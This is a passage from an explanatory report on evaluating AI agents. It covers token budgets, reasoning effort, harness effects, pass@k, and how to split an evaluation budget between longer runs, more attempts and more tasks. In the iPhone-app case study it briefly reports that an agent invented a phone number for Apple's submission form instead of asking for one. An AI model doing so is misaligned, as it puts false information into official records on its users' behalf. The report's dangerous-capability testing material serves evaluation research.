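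AISI's power law also predicts a larger effect of budget than AISI observed. If the tokens needed for a task grow in proportion to the time it takes a human, agents with 20 times the budget should complete tasks 20 times as long, or about 70 times as long with an exponent of 0.7. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so running out of tokens can't be the only reason agents fail on longer tasks. The power law describes the best run by any agent, while an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed reliably. The shortage of very long tasks may also have held the measured horizon down.

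Modest budgets can also make agents look weaker relative to people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent on PaperBench but had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars of human work. joelbkr expects recent models to do much better with larger budgets, though this is a forecast, not a measurement. He accepts that PaperBench's time limit was reasonable in April 2025, when the best agents stopped improving after a few hours.

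### Why newer models gain more

According to AISI, many older agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed runs. But models released since about November 2025 can keep making progress on hacking tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve them. For a task of average difficulty, their regression results imply the following changes from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark.

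| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens needed, compared with the oldest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Short hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | about a quarter |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | about two thirds |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | about half |
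| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | about four fifths |

The team concludes that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That fits most of the table, but efficiency on hacking challenges also improved substantially. Even on challenges that every model could solve, the newest model needed about two fifths of the output tokens.

Efficiency and reach have opposite effects on what a modest budget misses. If a model only became more efficient, it would solve the same tasks with a smaller budget, and the evaluator would miss less. But newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need long runs, and a small budget would end many of those runs before they succeed. On hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach seems to have had the stronger effect, because newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had started to succeed. On the other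 three benchmarks, this gain differed little between older and newer models.

AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The gap between small and large budgets can widen only while a benchmark still has hard enough tasks. With just 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest short-suite tasks on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six, so a larger budget could add almost nothing to their scores on those tasks.

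### Why some curves keep rising

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work. An agent writing code can run it, see an error and try again. An agent giving medical advice has no comparable test, which may be why HealthBench scores stayed flat.

The two feedback conditions in the AISI study support part of this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The smaller gain is more relevant to ordinary use because people who ask expert questions usually can't check the answers. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no significant effect on whether agents eventually succeeded. These agents could run code, so they may already have had much of the information they needed.

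But the ability to check work doesn't fully explain the gains from larger budgets. SWE-Bench Pro agents can run code, yet they gained almost nothing from the second half of their budget. Agents on Humanity's Last Exam gained 8.3 points with no tools or feedback. HealthBench agents in the feedback condition saw their exact score after every answer, yet the larger budget added only half a point. Some HealthBench questions may depend on facts the models never learned, which the agents couldn't supply by thinking longer and had no tools to look up. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the grader or the scaffold may have contributed to the small gain.

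More broadly, the team suggests that curves rise on tasks where the agent can use more tokens productively, such as by searching, revising or testing. This interpretation fits the results, but the team arrived at it after seeing them. A better test would vary how easily agents can check their work while keeping the tasks the same.

### Real and false plateaus

Some plateaus seem to be real. In February 2026, METR (2026) was concerned that it had stopped Claude Opus 4.5 too early when running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. It quadrupled the token limit to 32 million, and its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own findings on hacking may not hold for all software tasks.

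The plateau on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to interpret. With feedback, 69% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31% ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. Only 0.3% reached the limit of 30 million tokens, compared with 13% on TerminalBench, where scores kept rising. The larger budget therefore could not have raised the SWE-Bench Pro score much. These agents ran out of new answers in this scaffold, but a different scaffold might get more correct answers from the same model.

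A low turn cap can make scores plateau even when the model could do better with more turns. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent stopped after 50 turns would have used about half a million tokens, so raising its token limit from 1 million to 30 million would change nothing. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that tokens didn't matter. Time limits can have the same effect, especially on models that respond slowly.

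Evaluators can compare models with people to tell a limit of the model from a limit of the test. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. No problem had a known best solution, so there was always room to improve. The team compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. All four agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but more and more slowly. In a programming contest, the strongest human competitors overtook the agents after a few days and were still improving. Their progress showed that the problem had plenty of room left, so the slowdown came from the agents or their scaffolds.

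Elo ratings record which solution is better but not by how much, so a steady rise in rating may reflect very small improvements. On one of Liu and colleagues' example problems, an improvement from 2.634 to 2.635 set a new record.

Comparing cheap and expensive runs is a poor way to find where accuracy plateaus. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. But a run can become expensive because the agent is stuck, so this pattern doesn't show how accuracy would change if every agent had a higher spending limit.

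### More thinking at each step

Most recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, whereas a token budget controls how long the agent can go on. The AISI study kept effort high throughout and changed only the budget, so results on effort neither confirm nor refute its findings.

Results on higher reasoning effort are mixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, about what we would expect if effort had no consistent effect. Gains are also uneven among newer models. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.2's score rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from 70.2% to 73.8%, but its lowest tested setting already included some reasoning. On the financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0*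 (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 at low effort and 90.1 at maximum, with one attempt per task.

Higher effort can also cost much more without improving quality. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports that agents used more tokens and wrote longer code as effort rose, but their results improved on only some measures.

An improved average can hide losses on individual tasks. In one comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the agent solved 16 more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that it had solved at lower effort. These losses may be due to chance, because an agent can fail a task it solved before even if nothing about it has changed. An evaluator who makes one run at each setting can't tell whether the extra effort caused the losses.

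### The scaffold can matter more than the budget

ARC-AGI-3 shows how strongly the effect of effort can depend on the scaffold. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

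ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each effort setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

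The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, but at different effort settings. At high effort, switching from Standard to Provider Adapter added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. Raising effort from low to maximum also added 45 points in the Standard harness, but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness. An evaluator could therefore conclude that effort matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the harness.

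Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, even though the model reasoned more before each move. A likely reason is that a model that has figured out a game needs fewer moves to finish it. An evaluator who chooses low effort to save money may therefore get a worse score and pay more.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score for its own model,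 but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this finding.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness is more useful for finding the most a model can do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger token budget would not have restored the reasoning that the official harness discarded, so an evaluator who saw a flat curve there would have done better to change the harness before increasing the token budget.

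## How should a fixed budget be split between longer runs, more attempts and more tasks?

An evaluator can spend a fixed budget on longer runs, more attempts at each task or more tasks. Longer runs reduce how much capability the evaluator misses by stopping too early. More attempts reduce the effect of luck in any single attempt, and more tasks reduce the effect of luck in the choice of tasks. The best split depends on which of these errors is largest and how much it costs to reduce it.

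### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators often summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs at a task succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten.

The formula applies to a single task. For a whole benchmark, evaluators average pass@k over the tasks, and the result depends on how the successes are spread across them. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, so one long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance at every task, 25 short runs solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long run. But if it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 25 short runs solve only 5%. One short run per task gives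 an average score of 5% in both cases, so that score can't distinguish them.

Evaluators with more than k runs per task can use all of them. If c of m runs succeed, the chance that a random set of k runs contains a success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *cua-speedrun* (2026) uses this estimate for GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, with five runs each at low reasoning effort. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs and six tasks in none. Its pass@1 was therefore 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88%, so the four extra runs revealed almost nothing.

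Repeated runs revealed much more in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. In a single run, the model would have solved between four and eight of those 11 on average.

McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare one long run with ten runs that were each a tenth as long. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over six models.

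| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain from splitting | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9–10 million |
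| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23–30 million |

Dividing the last column by ten gives the length each short run must reach before splitting the tokens works better than one long run. It is about 2,300 tokens on HealthBench and 22,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to write an answer. On the other three benchmarks, it ranges from half a million to 3 million tokens. Agents there have to explore files, write code and test it, and every new run repeats that work.

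The HealthBench gain is probably too high because noisy grading, which may have inflated the gain from resubmission, also affects pass@10. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38. Compared with two stronger models, their grading model overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 and underrated 18% by as much. Such symmetric errors cancel out in an average but not in pass@10, which needs only one success in ten, so their argument that the errors cancel out does not apply here. If errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would be overrated by that much 84% of the time. The true figure is lower because errors cluster on the same conversations. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a similar check.

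On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models get more out of a single long run. Newer models also solve more tasks on the first attempt, so repeats can add less. With six models per benchmark and only 12 FrontierMath tasks, the trend is suggestive at best, but it fits the results for much smaller models in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026). Given the same number of tokens, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did better by sampling repeatedly than by using Self-Refine or Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work.

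These comparisons assume that someone can recognise the successful run. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, so pass@k reasonably measures what an attacker could achieve by retrying. A person with a medical question can't pick the best of ten answers so easily. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) therefore calls pass@k an optimistic bound and recommends reporting it with pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

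### Several submissions in one run

An agent that can submit more than one answer gets several attempts within a single run. How much this raises the score depends on what the agent learns after each submission. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, resubmission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when agents learned whether their answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it.

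Feedback can inflate a score because it lets an agent guess by elimination. Suppose a question has five plausible answers and the agent picks among them at random. With one submission, it will be right 20% of the time. If feedback rules out each wrong guess, it will always reach the right answer by the fifth submission, with no more knowledge of the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent this, but open questions can also have a short list of plausible answers. Feedback also ends the run at the first correct answer, so the agent can't replace it with a wrong one. Such feedback is realistic when the user would have it too, as with code that either runs or crashes, or a proof that software can check.

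For agents without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, it made no difference. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. The comparison between one long run and ten short ones gave the same result under all three scoring rules.

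On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents achieved 90% of their total gain within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they needed 12 or 13, which is consistent with working through a list of candidate answers. On TerminalBench, they needed five with feedback and 14 without it.

### More attempts or more tasks

The statistics of this choice come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The results then vary for two reasons. Between-task variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from task to task. Within-task variance measures how much the result changes when the model repeats the same task. With n tasks and k runs per task,

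variance of the average score = (between + within / k) / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% margin of error is about twice that. More tasks reduce both parts of the variance, but more runs per task reduce only the second. For pass-or-fail tasks with an average success rate p, the two variances add up to p(1 − p).

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

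If the evaluator has a fixed number of runs and plenty of tasks, one run per task is best. When B runs are spread evenly over n tasks, the variance of the average score is (between-task variance / n) + (within-task variance / B), and only the first term depends on how the runs are divided. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, illustrate this with 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. They assume that between-task variance is typically five times within-task variance, but in their own tests on GAIA, a set of questions for agents with tools, the ratio was only about 0.4 to 3.4. At 0.4, the standard error would still be about 60% lower.

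*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement and states its condition, which is that extra independent prompts are available at no cost. For agent evaluations, a new task can take days or weeks to build. If each task costs c_t to build and each run costs c_r, the total cost is n × (c_t + k × c_r). Minimising the variance for a fixed total gives

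best k = √[(within × c_t) / (between × c_r)]

Suppose the between-task variance is 0.15 and the within-task variance is 0.06, which fits a model with an average success rate of 30%. If a task costs $500 to build and a run costs $10, the best k is √20, or between 4 and 5. This table shows what $54,000 would buy.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 103 | 4.2 |
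| 4 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 98 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 77 | 4.5 |

Anywhere from two to ten runs per task gives nearly the same precision, and a single run gives a standard error only 10% above the minimum.

Costs can change the best number of runs per task more. At $397 per run, the average for GPT-6 Astra on the long terminal tasks, the formula gives a value below 1, so the evaluator should run each task once. If ten models are tested on the same tasks, each model's share of the building cost is $50 per task, and one or two runs are enough. If tasks cost nothing to build, the formula gives zero, so the evaluator should run each task once until the tasks run out. Any remaining money can only go to repeats or longer runs.

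With the variances in this example, running each task eight times would reduce the standard error by only 13%. Using eight times as many existing tasks would reduce it by 65% for the same running cost. Hugging Face estimated that eight runs per task would cost $320,000 for the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, but its purpose was to measure reliability, which requires repeated runs.

### How much results vary between runs

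The best number of runs per task depends on how much of the variance in results comes from differences between tasks, and this share varies widely across models and tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each GAIA task. On the easiest level, differences between tasks made up 77% of the variance for GPT-5. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the share was 30%. With the costs above, the best number of runs per task would be about 4 for GPT-5 and 11 for GPT-4o. The researchers marked any run that took more than 120 seconds as wrong, so some of the variation may reflect slow connections rather than the models.

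*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) also finds large differences between models. An agent got the same result in all three runs on 93% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 78% to 79% with DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. Results on a single task can vary much more than these averages suggest. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs of the same task, although the software started from an identical state each time.

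Such differences can affect the average even on a large benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* draws on 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluators used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model choose its most likely next token every time.

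*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread such variation. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four runs per task. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. The two sessions ended with 103 and 97 successes in 512 runs. Within-task variance made up 34% of the total variance, and the standard error from repeating the same tasks was 1.0 point per session. That figure is right if only those 128 tasks matter, but the formula above gives 3.0 points if we treat them as a sample of a wider field.

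The opposite mistake is to count every run as an independent observation. With the variances in the $500 example, running 100 tasks ten times each gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 1.4 points, which is too low because repeated runs of the same task share its difficulty. Miller warns against this calculation, but Mustahsan and colleagues use it in one of their formulas for the margin of error.

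An evaluator can estimate the within-task and between-task variances in a pilot. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with 100 tasks and ten runs of each. The evaluator then increases k, the number of runs per task, until the within-task variance divided by k is much smaller than the between-task variance. The procedure doesn't account for the cost of a new task, so it can lead to more repeats when the money would be better spent on unused tasks. It is also expensive for agents, because 1,000 runs at $10 each cost $10,000.

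The number of runs can vary by task. *Position* (2025), an argument for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics. The evaluator makes a few runs of every task, then sets each task's number of runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. This avoids wasting money on tasks that the model always or never solves.

Neyman allocation has a serious drawback for testing dangerous capabilities, because it can stop running tasks that the agent rarely solves. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, it has an 86% chance of failing all of the first three runs. The task's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no more runs. A rare success barely affects the average but could matter a great deal for safety. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving every unsolved task a minimum number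 of runs, particularly if the agent made partial progress.

### Tasks that resemble each other

Adding tasks helps much less if they are variations on the same idea. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

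A standard formula from survey statistics describes the effect. If each source supplies m tasks and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For the templates, ρ was about 0.74, so the factor for ten problems per template is 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The observed increase was larger than the formula predicts because the comparison set of 100 templates covered much of the available pool, which made its error unusually small.

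Real coding tasks were far less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation was 0.037 or less. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Choosing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than choosing at random, because it guaranteed a spread across repositories.

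Qiu also tested whether evaluators could plan for this before spending any money. Using public results from ten earlier systems, Qiu predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three systems worked nearly as well. The prediction was less accurate for individual systems because the correlation varied between them.

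The same problem could arise in safety tests. If an evaluator makes 50 versions of one simulated break-in by changing names and passwords, the results will mostly show whether the model can handle that one break-in. The evaluator could learn more from a few new scenarios than from all 50 versions, even if each new scenario costs much more to build.

### Comparing two models

Repeated attempts at each task become more valuable when the goal is to find the better of two models. If both models attempt the same tasks, a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out of the difference. The random variation between runs of the same task, which repeats reduce, doesn't cancel.

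*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. It found that when models were compared question by question, run-to-run noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a gap between two models' separate averages has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

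The imbalance was largest for closely related models. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the run-to-run standard error on SWE-bench Verified was about six times the error from the choice of tasks, so the within-task variance was about 36 times the between-task variance. In the earlier cost example, a repeat would cost $20 because both models have to run. The best number of repeats is then √(36 × 500 / 20) = 30, compared with 4 or 5 for a single average.

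If tasks are free, running each one once is still best, but running fewer tasks several times each is only slightly less precise. With a ratio of 36, five runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error only 5% higher than one run on each of 500. An evaluator with a small set of good tasks can therefore compare similar models accurately by running the set many times. If all the tasks come from one narrow field, the comparison may not hold for other kinds of tasks.

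### Longer runs or more tasks

Short runs let an evaluator cover many tasks, but they underestimate what the model could do with more tokens. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias. The usual way to weigh the two errors together is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model's success rate is

0.30 + 0.10 × log₁₀(millions of tokens per run)

and the evaluator wants to know its success rate at 50 million tokens, which is 47%. With 2.5 million tokens, the model succeeds only 34% of the time, so short runs have a bias of 0.13. At $0.20 per million tokens, a short run costs $0.50 and a long run costs $10. The example assumes that every run uses its whole budget and that the evaluator makes one run at each independent task, with no charge for the tasks.

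The next table gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the error in percentage points. The last column uses the run length with the smallest error for each budget.

| Total budget | Runs of 2.5 million tokens | Runs of 50 million tokens | Best single length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 13.8 (100 tasks) | 22.3 (5 tasks) | 11.8 (35 tasks, 7 million tokens) |
| $140 | 13.3 (280 tasks) | 13.3 (14 tasks) | 8.9 (50 tasks, 14 million tokens) |
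| $500 | 13.1 (1,000 tasks) | 7.1 (50 tasks) | 5.8 (100 tasks, 25 million tokens) |
| $2,000 | 13.0 (4,000 tasks) | 3.5 (200 tasks) | 3.3 (256 tasks, 39 million tokens) |

With a budget below about $140, many short runs give a smaller error than a few long ones. Above that, long runs are better, and the gap keeps widening because the error of the short runs cannot fall below 13 points. Runs of intermediate length are better than both, especially near $140. As the budget grows, the best run length moves towards the 50 million tokens that the evaluator wants to know about.

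The cost of building tasks strengthens the case for long runs. If a task costs $500 to build, each new task costs $500.50 with a short run and $510 with a long one. Keeping runs short saves the evaluator less than 2% and leaves the full bias of short runs, so long runs are better for any budget that pays for at least two tasks. The case is also stronger when tasks are scarce, because an evaluator with only 50 suitable tasks can't spend the savings from short runs on more tasks.

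The break-even point also depends on the slope of the curve. If success rose by only 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, as it did on SWE-Bench Pro near the largest budgets, the bias would be 1.3 points and short runs would be better up to a budget of roughly $12,000. An evaluator doesn't know the slope in advance, but earlier models or a few long runs can provide a rough estimate. A few long runs can also help correct the bias in the short ones, as a later section discusses.

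### Ranking models and finding dangerous capabilities

Bias matters less for ranking two models, because it cancels out if both lose the same number of points in short runs. An evaluator can then use short runs on many tasks, as long as the models' capability curves don't cross.

Suppose a second model starts higher but gains less from extra tokens, with a success rate of 0.33 + 0.05 × log₁₀(millions of tokens). At 2.5 million tokens, it leads the first model by 35% to 34%. The curves cross at about 4 million tokens, and at 50 million the first model leads by 47% to 41.5%. More short runs would make the evaluator more confident in a ranking that is wrong for long runs. This is a real risk when comparing model generations, since newer models gained more from extra tokens on several benchmarks. A few long runs of each model would show whether the gap between them changes as the token budget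 grows.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do any of a set of dangerous tasks can't rely on errors cancelling out. If every success needs more tokens than the limit allows, the chance of success on each run is zero, and so is pass@k for any number of runs. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, an evaluator could have repeated the attack thousands of times, or added thousands of tasks of similar length, without seeing a single success.

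Once runs are long enough for success to be possible, spreading them over different tasks before repeating any task is usually better. Suppose a model can do only one of 20 dangerous tasks and succeeds at it half of the time. One run at each task has a 50% chance of finding the capability, while 20 runs at one randomly chosen task have only a 5% chance. A second run at every task raises the chance to 75%.

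Repeating short runs on new models can still reveal some capabilities that previous models lacked. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to need fewer tokens to reach a 5% success rate on all six benchmarks where they checked this. A task that one generation of models can't complete within a given token limit may therefore become possible for the next.

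## What can one very expensive evaluation show?

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for testing agents deeply on a few tasks. It argues that evaluators need large samples only to estimate averages. To find the upper limit of what an agent can do, they need to see its best performance, with enough money and help to get past accidental obstacles. Kapoor was also the first author of the leaderboard described earlier, which took the opposite approach.

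The team uses the term open-world evaluation for a long, messy, real-world task that people assess by studying closely what the agent did. Five dimensions separate these evaluations from ordinary benchmarks:

- **Openness:** the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of working in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment.
- **Complexity and duration:** the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
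- **Number of tasks:** there are few enough tasks for people to examine each one closely.
- **Human intervention:** people may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the capability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** the result rests mainly on the agent's logs, not on a score averaged over many runs.

No single dimension is decisive. The last two depend most on having few tasks. An agent may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it or a server crashes. An evaluator can fix such problems by hand in one run but not in hundreds.

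### An iPhone app

In the team's first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. The team was less interested in the code than in the steps around it, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports web browsing and long tasks. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

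The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on development and submission. The rest paid for checking whether Apple had made a decision. The team had shortened the interval between checks from 30 minutes to five, and estimates that a better scaffold could cut the total cost by a factor of ten. The total is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task was. Setting up the environment took another $50 and about eight hours of staff time, which at almost any wage would cost more than that $25.

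The agent needed human help five times. Four were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a crash in OpenClaw. Only one was avoidable, when the agent lost track of login details the team had already given it. An automated benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure.

The logs contained two details that a pass-or-fail score would not have included. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Without being told to, it also found a way to check on the review that cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

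Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot contains obvious formatting errors. The experiment shows that an agent can get a simple app through review almost unaided, but not that it can make a good one. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team also didn't learn how the agent would handle a rejection.

### A compiler and 25 rebuilt programs

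A much larger experiment at Anthropic in February 2026 tested whether agents could write a compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

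The agents also reached a limit. Even with all optimisations on, their compiler produces less efficient code than GCC, a widely used free compiler, with all optimisations off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some processors. Carlini tried hard to fix these weaknesses but only partly succeeded, because new features kept breaking old ones. The repairs that failed are better evidence of this limit than the agents' success is, because they suggest that spending more money in that scaffold would have achieved little.

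In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. They can run the original program, read its documentation and see some of the tests. In the first experiments, each attempt had a budget of 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs. One run on a large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so that run would now exceed the time limit.

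Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need two to 17 weeks without AI. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test, so gotree counts as unsolved. Opus 4.7 had the highest score at the launch, solving 56% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some of that score may come from memory, because the original programs are public. But agents also rebuilt programs that showed no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some that did.

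Kapoor and colleagues include MirrorCode in their survey of open-world evaluations, although only its length and complexity fit that description well. It runs in a sandbox, has 25 target programs, uses automatic scoring and allows no human help. MirrorCode shows that evaluators can test deeply while keeping fixed tasks and automatic grading.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The clearest comparison between a modest budget and a very large one comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, selected 68 conjectures that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. An agent solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean, so software can check the answer.

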